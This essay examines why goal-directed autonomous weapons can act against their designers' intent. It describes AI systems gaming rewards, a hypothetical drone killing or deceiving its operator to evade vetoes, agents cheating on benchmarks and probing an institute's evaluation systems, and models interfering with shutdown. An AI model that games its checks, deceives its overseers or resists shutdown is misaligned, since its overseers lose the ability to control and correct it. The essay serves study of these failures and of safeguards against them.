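# Machines that decide to kill in war: why goal-directed weapons can act against their designers' intent, and whether human reluctance makes up for it

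## How a weapon is given a goal

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s on, arguably counts as one, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Newer designs add machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from data or practice instead of from a programmer's explicit instructions. People have to give any such weapon a goal, and the goal they give it may differ from the one they have in mind. AI safety researchers study that difference in game-playing programs, chatbots and household robots. Armies have dealt with a version of it among their own officers for about 150 years.

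Suppose a brigade commander orders the destruction of the air defences in a valley because transport helicopters must fly up it at dawn. She wants the helicopters to fly safely. She also wants many things she doesn't mention, because any officer would take them for granted. Some come from the law of war: telling combatants from civilians (distinction), not causing civilian harm excessive in relation to the military gain (proportionality), and protecting people who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight (those *hors de combat*). Others are common sense, such as sparing a battery that her own troops captured overnight. All of this is part of her intent, which is what a commander or designer wants, including what they would answer if asked about a case they did not foresee.

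Her staff must now turn the intent into a specification, meaning the rules, score, training data or written instructions that convey it to a machine. They load a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, with a box on the map, a two-hour window and the signal patterns of three radar types. They enter nothing about the helicopters or the captured battery. At 04:40 the seeker picks up a matching signal inside the box, and the munition dives. The signal comes from the captured battery, where friendly soldiers have switched on the radar to see how it works. Every component functions correctly and the munition meets its specification exactly, but it kills soldiers on its own side.

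### Four ways to put a goal into a weapon

The munition in the valley runs on hand-written rules. It attacks when conditions set by engineers and operators are met. People can read such rules, argue about them and check them line by line, and a few researchers have tried to write the laws of war in this form. But rules cover only the cases their writers thought of, and for some targets nobody can write a rule. For example, no engineer can specify, pixel by pixel, what a missile launcher looks like under a camouflage net.

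To make a weapon recognize a launcher, engineers train a classifier. People label thousands of images as "launcher" or "not launcher", and a training procedure adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The weapon then attacks whenever the network's probability *p* for "launcher" passes some threshold, so the threshold expresses the designers' intent as much as the images do. Let *C* be the harm of hitting something that is not a launcher and *M* the harm of letting a launcher go. Attacking has the lower expected harm only when (1 − *p*)*C* < *pM*, that is, when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*). A commander who thinks a wrong attack is 99 times as bad as a missed launcher needs a threshold of 0.99. But this calculation is only as reliable as *p*, and a network's probabilities can be trusted, if at all, only for images like those in its training set.

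A third method, reinforcement learning, uses trial and error instead of labels. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns by repeated attempts to maximise a numerical reward. The designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour during training. The system, usually in a simulator, learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy towards the highest expected total score, *J*(π) = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ]. The designer decides only what earns points and does not tell the system how to fly or when to fire.

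The most recent way to give a weapon a goal is in ordinary language. An officer types the order to a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to follow written instructions, and the model works out the steps. Just Security reports that the company Scale AI calls this kind of approach "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. The typed order specifies only part of the goal, because the model's training fills in whatever the words leave open, and nobody can tell from reading the order how it will do so.

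Designers can combine these methods. A classifier can operate within hand-written limits on place and time, and a language model can direct drones that fly using a learned policy.

### Where the goal goes wrong

The captured radar shows the simplest gap between specification and intent, in which someone left something out. The same gap is more dangerous in systems that learn, because training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest. Suppose designers reward a drone with one point each time a radar in the valley goes silent. A policy that destroys four radars earns four points. A policy that repeatedly swoops at the crews until they switch their radars off, then withdraws until they switch them on again, earns points for as long as the battery lasts and leaves the air defences intact. Researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking, when a system meets its specification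 in a way that defeats the intent.

A 2022 definition, restated in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), gives a formal test for this flaw. If *r*\* is a reward that would capture the intent completely and *r̂* is the one the designers wrote, the two form a hackable pair when some policy π scores higher than another policy π′ under *r̂* but lower under *r*\*. The swooping drone and the destroying drone follow such policies. The definition requires only that the policies exist. Whether training finds the bad one depends on how widely the system searches, so a flaw that did no harm for years can become harmful with a stronger learner.

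Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, most of them first-hand, and they distinguish flawed scores from flawed simulators. In the second case the score may be reasonable, but the simulator permits acts that its builders believed impossible, and the system learns to use them. The accounts show that this happens to experts working on their own systems, but not how often, because they were collected for being surprising.

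Language models can also game a task that someone has only just given them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures this "deployment-time" gaming in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. If a staff officer asked a model for a strike plan with an estimated civilian toll below ten, the model could meet the request either by finding a better plan or by choosing the most optimistic way to estimate the toll.

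A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct specification. Suppose the designers award a point for each launcher destroyed and a heavy penalty for hitting anything else, but every launcher on the training range stands next to a tall radio mast. "Fly to the launcher" and "fly to the mast" then earn identical scores in training. In a valley where launchers and masts stand apart, the drone could fly skilfully to a mobile-phone mast. This is goal misgeneralisation: learning a goal that fits the training conditions but is wrong elsewhere. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in several deep learning systems in *Goal Misgeneralization*, but acknowledged that they had built many of the examples to show the effect, so those examples give little indication of how likely it is in practice. Hand-written rules cannot fail in this way because they involve no learning, which is a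 real argument for using them.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives hypothetical military examples of both failures. In its example of reward hacking, a system told to reduce the sound of gunfire attacks construction sites and fireworks. In its example of goal misgeneralisation, a surveillance drone ordered to track enemy movements starts following aid convoys, though this could equally illustrate a vague specification. The two failures can be told apart by scoring the act against the specification as written. If hitting the phone mast would have lost the drone points, the drone learned the wrong goal, whereas if it would have earned points, the designers specified the wrong one. An order in ordinary language may have no score attached, which makes the failures harder to tell apart.

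The last gap is between the tests and the battlefield. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those it meets in use. Colijn and Podar explain that developers usually hide this problem by splitting one dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other, so the test images share their terrain, season and cameras with the training images. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) give the example of a vision system that learned mostly from desert scenes and struggles in jungle. They add that a weapon can pass a prototype demonstration in an operational environment, level 7 of the 9 on the Pentagon's usual readiness scale, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Conditions can also shift in one place during a long war, as uniforms and equipment change. The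 shift may only make a weapon miss, but it can also reveal that the weapon learned the wrong goal, as when masts and launchers no longer stand side by side.

Malfunction, deception and deliberate misuse can also cause wrongful attacks, but they are distinct from these gaps between goal and intent. A malfunction is a broken part or a coding error, which engineers can repair without asking what anyone wanted. Deception is the enemy's use of decoys, false signals or jamming. In deliberate misuse, a commander orders a criminal attack, such as one on a market, and the weapon does what the commander intended. Deception is the hardest of the three to separate from these gaps, because a decoy works only when the weapon treats "looks like a launcher" as equivalent to "is a launcher".

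The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, groups coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated battlefield situations under the single word "failure". It focuses on unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or things that those responsible did not mean to attack, whatever the cause. Grouping the causes together is sensible for counting accidents but less so for preventing them, because a better fuse does not correct a badly chosen reward.

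### Who selects the target

How far any of these errors can spread depends on which decisions a person makes. The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. By that standard the munition in the valley was autonomous, because the staff chose radar types and a box to search, and no person chose the captured radar. The same munition would have been semi-autonomous if an operator had selected one launcher at one grid reference.

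Academic writers usually speak of a loop instead. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, a person watches and can stop it. The second corresponds to the Pentagon's "operator-supervised autonomous weapon". Definitions of an autonomous weapon vary, however. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues define one as an artificial agent that adapts its own internal states to achieve a goal, so it can have a human in, on or out of the loop.

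The level of human control is also partly a choice. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described operators making the final decision on every attack. The target can also change after a person selects it. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a drone swarm is launched at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether attacking them one by one still counts as attacking what a person selected.

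Human approval is only as good a safeguard as the person giving it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can make that approval a formality. Policy may also be moving away from requiring approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's account of an April 2026 targeting doctrine that envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor.

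### Why war is a hard setting

Most machine-learning products improve by making mistakes in public use, but weapons can't, and the cases that matter most are rare. If the chance of a wrongful attack is *p* per engagement, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 300 flawless trials rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about one in a hundred. Ruling out error rates above one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 flawless trials, all of which must resemble the battles in which the weapon will be used.

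An enemy will try to exploit the way a weapon finds its target. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) identifies three differences between military and civilian robotics: the intent to harm, an adversary who thinks, and the race to decide faster than the other side. An air-defence crew that learns what the munition homes on will switch off its radar, or set up a cheap decoy transmitter beside a school. Faster decisions leave a supervisor less time to notice a mistake. Jamming can cut the radio link, so someone must decide beforehand whether the weapon will then stop or carry on.

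Blanchard and colleagues warn that one malfunction can set off a chain of unintended engagements. An error in the software is also present in every munition that runs it.

### How armies handle the same problem with people

Human subordinates receive incomplete specifications too. The U.S. Army's manual on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), starts from the premise that no plan can account for every possibility. It therefore prescribes mission command, an approach that descends from the nineteenth-century Prussian army. Along with the task, the commander states the operation's purpose and the end state she wants, in a paragraph at most. This statement is called the commander's intent, which is narrower than intent as defined above because it covers only what she writes down. When existing orders no longer make sense, subordinates are supposed to depart from them and serve the purpose. A lieutenant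 who knew that the valley order was given for the sake of the helicopters would radio back about the odd signal from the captured battery, or leave it alone.

The manual's best illustration is an exchange of letters from 1864. Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources, but left the plan to Sherman and asked him to submit it. Sherman sent his plan within the week and said in his own words that the purpose was to keep Johnston so busy that he could spare no troops to use against the other Union armies. Grant had not stated that purpose in the passage the manual quotes. Sherman's reply let Grant check that Sherman had understood his intent.

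This works because the two men already shared a great deal. The U.S. Army says shared understanding comes from common doctrine, schooling, training and talk, takes time to build, and is lost without upkeep. Machines have little of this. Hepworth and colleagues still want commanders to delegate to machines through intent, because constant control slows the machines down and fails when links break. But they reproduce a mixed assessment of which principles of mission command carry over to machines. Risk acceptance gets a "Yes" and mutual trust a "No", while shared understanding, commander's intent and disciplined initiative each get "Yes and No".

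The question is harder to settle with language models, because a model can paraphrase the commander's paragraph as fluently as Sherman did. Sherman's paraphrase was good evidence because of everything Grant knew about him. A model's paraphrase is weaker evidence, because the model can also exploit a loophole in the instructions it has just restated.

Human reluctance is one more safeguard, and no one has to write it into an order. It comes in at least three kinds, which act at different moments. A soldier may be unwilling to kill, even with a lawful target in the sights. A person who approves targets may be unwilling to accept a machine's verdict. An armed force may be unwilling to field a weapon it does not trust. In a study by Lushenko and Sparrow, which Hepworth and colleagues cite, U.S. military cadets were more willing to deploy alongside machines under human direction than in teams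 where the machine gave the direction. This is some evidence for the second kind, but stated preferences are weak evidence of what people will do. An approver also needs a reason to doubt a target, and on a screen the captured radar in the valley would have looked just like an enemy one.

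## The drone that attacked its operator: a 2023 thought experiment

A person's refusal to kill protects someone only if the weapon acts on it. In May 2023, at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit on air and space combat in London, Colonel Tucker Hamilton described a drone that did not act on its operator's refusal. Hamilton was the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He had worked on a system that takes control of an F-16 fighter to prevent a crash, which pilots had resisted because it took control from them, and he was now involved in test flights of F-16s that fly themselves.

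The society published Robinson and Bridgewater's account of his talk in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. In Hamilton's story, the Air Force trained an AI-controlled drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but a human operator had to approve each strike and sometimes refused. The drone then killed the operator. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

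Robinson and Bridgewater called this a "simulated test" and quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation". Screenshots spread on social media, and several news outlets repeated the story. On 2 June the society added a correction. Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke", that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. He still said the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

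Nobody has produced evidence that the test took place, and its only source has retracted the claim. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*, rated it "False". The denial still leaves some questions open. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* noted that press officers at headquarters might not know about an obscure, wholly virtual test at Hamilton's base in Florida. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) could not establish who had devised the thought experiment. An Air Force spokesperson also said that others had taken Hamilton's remarks out of context, but Hamilton's own explanation fits his quoted words better. Simple arithmetic can test his remaining claim, that the outcome is plausible.

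### What a veto costs the drone

Suppose a mission has ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator vetoes three. A drone that obeys scores 7. A drone that first removes the operator's power to veto can destroy all ten, and scores 10 minus *P*, the penalty the designers set for the method it uses. If that method is killing the operator, training favours it whenever 10 − *P* > 7, so whenever *P* is below 3. This threshold equals the number of vetoes, so it rises when the operator vetoes more sites. A penalty of 5 is enough to make obeying score higher here, but on a mission with 40 sites and 12 vetoes, obeying scores 28 and killing the operator scores 35.

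Each penalty prevents only behaviour that the designers have thought of. If they set the penalty for killing the operator at 1,000, the operator would be safe, but the drone could still earn the full 10 by destroying the communications tower. If they penalised that too, the drone could fly behind a ridge where the radio doesn't reach.

Hamilton's story leaves out what the drone may do when it receives no message from its operator, and all of this depends on that rule. The table gives the drone's scores under three possible rules, before any penalty, if it earns a point for every site it destroys, whether or not the operator approved.

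| Rule | Obey the vetoes | Try to fire despite a veto | Silence the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A veto is only a message | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| A veto blocks the shot, and silence permits it | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Every shot needs a "yes" | 7 | 7 | 0 |

If the drone can ignore a veto, it has no reason to attack the operator. If every shot needs a "yes", killing the operator would leave it unable to fire. The drone gains from attacking the operator only under the middle rule, which puts the person on the loop. Yet in Robinson and Bridgewater's account the human gave the final go or no-go, which sounds like the bottom row. The War Zone also asked how the drone could strike the operator if it needed human input before any strike. The middle rule is still plausible, because an armed force that wants its drones to keep fighting when the enemy jams the radio has to let them fire without hearing from anyone.

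Another repair is to award points only for kills that the operator approved. Silencing the operator then earns nothing, even if the drone can still fire. But the drone can still gain three points by turning the operator's three refusals into approvals. Suppose the operator refused one site because a bus was parked beside the launcher. If the drone photographs the site from the side where the launcher hides the bus, the operator may approve it. Nobody has to program the drone to deceive. If approaches from that side earned more approvals during training, the policy would come to favour them. This flaw would be harder to notice than a dead operator, since the mission log would show ten approved strikes.

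Designers could also deduct a point for every destroyed site that the operator would have refused, whether or not the refusal arrived. Silencing the operator would then earn 7 − 3 = 4 points. This is easy in a simulator, where the designers script the operator's decisions and know which three sites are off limits. It is harder in war, because the operator is there to judge cases that nobody could specify beforehand.

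### Could it happen in a real programme?

The story could come true only if the system scored points for strikes its operator had not approved, it was able to carry out the harmful act, it learned to do so in training, and nothing stopped it.

Leaving the operator's approval out of the score is an ordinary mistake. People who write a reward for attacking missile sites are focused on the sites and may assume that the operator's role is handled elsewhere.

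A drone in training can attack its operator only if the simulator makes that possible. The designers would have to give the operator a position on the map, make that position destructible, and write code that stops the vetoes once it is destroyed. A simulator for attacks on missile sites has little need of this, and a real operator may be in another country. But designers who care about jamming have good reason to model radio coverage, so a drone in training could discover what happens when it loses contact.

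Training finds a trick only by chance, which may take a great many attempts, but attempts are easy to run in simulation. Learned policies do exploit their scores in this way, as an AI pilot did in 2020 when it learned to fly head-on at its opponents. In one case that Dharna and colleagues collected, an AI system got round human oversight in a physical manipulation task.

A real programme would most likely stop the drone at the last condition. The War Zone asked why the drone only lost points for attacking its own side, when engineers could have fenced off the area electronically or fitted a remote kill switch. They could also put a short hand-written program between the learned policy and the weapon, so that no missile could launch without a valid approval code. The policy could not learn to bypass this program unless the program had a flaw. The drawback is that jamming the approval signal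 would also stop the drone from firing.

A drone that kills its operator is therefore unlikely, because designers would have to build a killable operator into the simulation and then leave out an obvious safeguard. It would take much less for a drone to drift out of radio range and fire there. A carelessly designed score and a rule, meant for jamming, that lets the drone fire when it loses contact would be enough. Hamilton's word "plausible" is fair for that version.

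### Can a machine be made to accept a veto?

Two theoretical papers from 2016 address the general problem. One tries to keep the veto from influencing what the machine learns, while the other treats the veto as a source of information.

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) starts from the fact that a learning system treats interruptions as part of its task. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant the shutdowns to discourage outdoor work. The paper calls a system safely interruptible if this kind of bias disappears over time, so that the system ends up acting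 as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Some learning methods have this property and others don't. Q-learning keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total future score from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it moves the estimate towards

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the maximum is taken over all the actions possible in the next situation *s*′. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action that the system actually took next, even if a person forced it. Imagine a drone that approaches a site and has to turn away because of a veto. Sarsa counts the forced turn against the approach and so learns that operators are bad for the score. Q-learning values the approach by the best action that could have followed, which is firing, so its estimates contain no gain from getting rid of the operator. Orseau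 and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa's update, replacing the forced action with one the system would have chosen itself, gives it the same property.

The assumptions are demanding. The designer must already have written a correct reward function, which Hamilton's fictional trainers had not. For these two methods, the proofs also need a finite world in which the system can always get from any situation to any other and tries every action repeatedly, whereas in war a mistake may be permanent. While learning, the system must sometimes carry on despite an interruption, or it may never find out what the interrupted action leads to. It is also uncertain whether the result holds for policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly towards a higher score. The drone would learn nothing from the veto itself, so if the radio failed, it would attack all ten sites.

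In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a human veto is valuable because it gives the machine information about the value of its action. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and let the human decide. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but does not know *U* exactly. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, letting the human decide is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the robot could get by choosing alone. It is strictly more whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

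Suppose a drone estimates a 70 per cent chance that a strike is worth +1 to its commander and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −2, perhaps because the radar might be a captured one. Firing at once is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average. Asking a perfect operator is worth 0.7, because the operator would block the bad strikes. If the operator makes the wrong call one time in ten, asking is worth 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.57, so the drone should still ask.

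Now suppose the drone is 99 per cent sure that the strike is good. Firing at once is worth 0.97 and asking the fallible operator only about 0.89, so the drone should bypass the operator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this conclusion in some settings. They point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. The conclusion is worrying for weapons because a classifier can be 99 per cent sure and wrong, and a drone that reasoned this way would treat a tired operator much as the car treats the toddler. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot can also be too uncertain, deferring so readily that it becomes too inefficient to be useful.

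Hamilton's drone has no uncertainty about its goal. Its score gives exactly one point for every destroyed site, so by that score every veto is an operator's error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would replace the fixed score with uncertainty about what the commander wants, but their model does not show how to train a network to have the right amount of uncertainty. The model also assumes that asking has no drawback, while a drone over an active missile battery may be shot down as it waits. Finally, it assumes that the human knows what the action is worth, but an operator looking at the captured radar on a screen would not.

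### How often current AI agents game their instructions

These theories concern idealised learners. Evidence about real systems comes mostly from language models acting as agents on a computer. Such an agent may not need thousands of random attempts to find a loophole, because it can read the files around it and work out where one is.

The newest figures come from a tracker run by the AI security company Gray Swan, which tests agents in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports reward-hacking rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. At the high end, Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

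Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, found higher rates of cheating. They gave nine agents difficult assignments and planted a way to cheat in most of them. In one, the agent has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. Average cheating rates across ten kinds of task ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Because the opportunities were planted, these rates don't show how often agents cheat in everyday work.

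Both tests put Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash among the worst, but other safety tests may not agree. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models through four agent-safety tests and found no sign that the rankings agreed. Specification gaming was only one of several kinds of risk those tests covered. A low rate on one benchmark is weak grounds for trusting a model elsewhere, especially with a weapon.

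Training appears to matter more than ability. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that share the same initial training. The one that then learned mainly by reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in 13.9 per cent of runs, against 0.6 per cent for the other, though their later training also differed in other ways. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every leading coding model tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. It attributes this to training environments that leaked answers.

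AI models sometimes act against people's wishes even when they understand them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the research organisation METR, describes models that exploited METR's scoring code even though they showed that they knew users would not want this. Phan and colleagues recorded Claude Opus 5 writing that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs and then opening the file in its next command.

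The closest thing to Hamilton's story happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models' hacking skills by having them find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one task that staff had set up wrongly, leaving no honest solution. A model given the task wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to break into the institute's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems. All five models tested tried to cheat, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some language models have also interfered with their own shutdown in staged tests.

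None of these tests involved weapons, but they offer evidence about the two remedies in the drone story, penalties and locks. Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" or a similar reminder to the task, which often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. Thaman removed opportunities to cheat, for example by making the grader's files inaccessible, and exploits fell by 87.7 per cent with no loss of performance on the tasks. These results favour the approval lock over the penalty.

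Even an agent that games its task only 0.8 per cent of the time has about a 55 per cent chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of doing so at least once in a hundred independent opportunities.

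## The AI pilot that flew head-on at its opponents, 2020

Hamilton's drone existed only in a story, but three years earlier real programs had learned to fight by maximizing a score. One of them used a tactic that American flying instructors forbid. In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky new technology for the Pentagon, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs flying simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, flew straight at its opponents, firing its gun, and swerved away at the last moment. Either it was exploiting a gap in the scoring, or it had found a good tactic that human pilots are too careful to use.

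DARPA started with dogfights, which are close-range battles between fighter aircraft, because pilots have to master them before moving on to harder missions, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023), an account of Lockheed Martin's entry. The AlphaDogfight Trials prepared the way for Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme to develop AI that pilots would trust. DARPA chose eight teams and gave them less than a year to prepare. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator, and its staff describe how the contest worked in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022).

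### How a program learns to dogfight

Fifty times per simulated second, each program received the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft and set its own throttle, rudder and other controls. Some teams wrote rules by hand, but both finalists used reinforcement learning.

This method has trouble getting started in a dogfight. A program scores only when its plane's nose is aimed almost exactly at an enemy within range, and an untrained program moving the controls at random may never do that. Its score then stays at zero, so it has nothing to learn from.

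Designers have two common remedies. Reward shaping adds points for steps towards the goal, such as closing in on the enemy. Curriculum learning starts the program on easy fights and makes them harder as it wins. The laboratory supplied opponents for this purpose, from "Zombie", which flew straight and level, to a program that had learned entirely by fighting older copies of itself. DeMay and colleagues think a good curriculum can make shaping unnecessary. They warn that shaping tends to encourage behaviour that is "often unintended or not in the spirit of the game", and that it limits what a program can discover, because the designers have already chosen part of the answer.

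### The score and what it left out

The simulator had no bullets. An aircraft damaged its enemy by keeping it inside a cone 2 degrees wide that extended from its own nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − *d*)/2500 for 500 ≤ *d* ≤ 3000,

and zero at any other distance. This gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 0.4 at 2,000 feet. If an aircraft starts with a health of 1, an enemy who aims steadily destroys it in 1 second at 500 feet, 1.25 seconds at 1,000 and 2.5 seconds at 2,000. An aircraft also lost if it went below 1,000 feet of altitude, and a fight with no winner after 300 seconds was a draw.

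Suppose two jets fly at each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second. They close from 3,000 feet to 500 feet in 1.4 seconds. A program that aims perfectly throughout does total damage of 1,250/1,760, or 0.71. A program that breaks off at 800 feet does only 0.55. The last 300 feet take up 12 per cent of the time and supply 23 per cent of the damage, so the program gains by continuing.

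The damage stops at 500 feet, when the jets are 0.28 seconds from colliding. Even a 9 g turn, about the limit for an F-16, moves a jet only about 12 feet sideways in that time. A program that keeps aiming until 500 feet will therefore pass very close to its opponent. The formula has no penalty for this, and Pope and colleagues list only gun damage and the altitude floor as ways to lose.

Real pilots have good reasons to turn away sooner. A jet that blows up its target at close range may fly into the wreckage and suck metal into its engine. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, American pilots in training normally stay at least 500 feet apart and don't face off directly, partly to avoid debris and partly to prevent collisions. The U.S. Navy training manual *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01* bans head-on gun attacks and sets a minimum range of 1,000 feet for tracking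 a target with the gun. Pilots also want to survive, and because nobody has to write that wish into their orders, it is easy to leave out of a program's score.

### What Heron's program did

Heron's program turned towards its opponent at the start of each fight and flew directly at it, sometimes passing within 100 feet. The Center for Public Integrity reported that it scored 213 kills against other programs and was killed 16 times. It won its semi-final 17–2 and beat Lockheed Martin's program 16–4 in the final. DeMay and colleagues attribute its success to aggressive and very accurate forward gun attacks.

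The program then fought a human pilot in a virtual-reality headset, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course with the call sign Banger. Banger had watched the earlier fights and tried to evade the opening attack. In the fifth fight he survived the first few passes by manoeuvring hard out of the program's plane of flight. He lost all five fights without firing a shot.

According to Tech Monitor, Heron's lead machine-learning engineer, Ben Bell, said in a Q&A after the dogfight that the company had used only reinforcement learning, with no hand-written expertise. The final program had trained against 102 others with different networks and reward structures. Bell also credited smooth control at a rate fast enough for "high aspect shots", which are taken from in front of the enemy or from the side.

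Heron does not appear to have published its reward functions, so it is unclear whether its engineers gave extra points for frontal attacks or the program learned the tactic from the damage formula. Lockheed Martin did publish its formulas, which show how such a tactic can arise.

### One missing angle

Lockheed's program consisted of three separately trained policies and a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. Its rewards depended on two angles. The track angle, θ, is how far its plane's nose points away from the enemy. The adverse angle, φ, is the plane's position around the enemy, from 0 degrees directly behind the enemy's tail to 180 degrees directly in front of the enemy's nose.

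One policy aimed for the "control zone", the region behind an enemy where nothing the enemy does can shake off its pursuer. With both angles divided by 180, its reward for position was

(θ − 2) × *S*(φ) − θ + 1,

where *S*(φ) is close to 0 when the program is behind the enemy and close to 1 when it is in front. Directly behind the enemy and aiming at it, the program gets +1. Aiming just as well from head-on, it gets −1, as low as its score when the enemy is on its tail.

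The other two policies were "shooters". Lockheed's engineers replaced the formula for position with −θ^(4/9), which reaches its best value, 0, whenever the nose points at the enemy. They removed the adverse angle, which had discouraged flying at the enemy's nose, without adding points for it, so a head-on approach scored as well as one from behind. Pope and colleagues report that the shooter policies learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

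The engineers had to add other common-sense rules by hand. One subtracted up to 4 points when the program flew below about 1,300 feet, which left a margin above the simulator's floor. They also penalized a later version of the control-zone policy for getting too close, to stop it from overshooting an enemy it was chasing. That penalty applied only behind the enemy, so it did not discourage head-on passes.

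In the final, Lockheed's program tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet, while Heron's kept coming. Lockheed's program landed 7 per cent more shots, but from farther away, so each did less damage. Pope and colleagues suspect that a change they made in training caused the program to break off. They had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to give the shooter policies more practice at close range, but the program had no information about how much health its opponent had left. They think it therefore learned to prioritise its next position over finishing off the enemy, and write that they "inadvertently trained our agent to allow giving away near victories".

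The published formulas suggest another cause. Lockheed's engineers counted the program's aim as useful only between about 1,000 and 2,900 feet, but penalised it for being in the enemy's sights between about 400 and 4,100 feet. For the more conservative of the two shooter policies, a nose-to-nose encounter at 2,000 feet gains 3 points and loses 3. At 800 feet it gains about 0.05 and still loses 3. Yet in the simulator's scoring, each aircraft does 0.88 damage per second at 800 feet, more than twice the rate at 2,000. The engineers had rewarded something like a human pilot's caution, which was a handicap under the contest's rules.

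### The same program on a different processor

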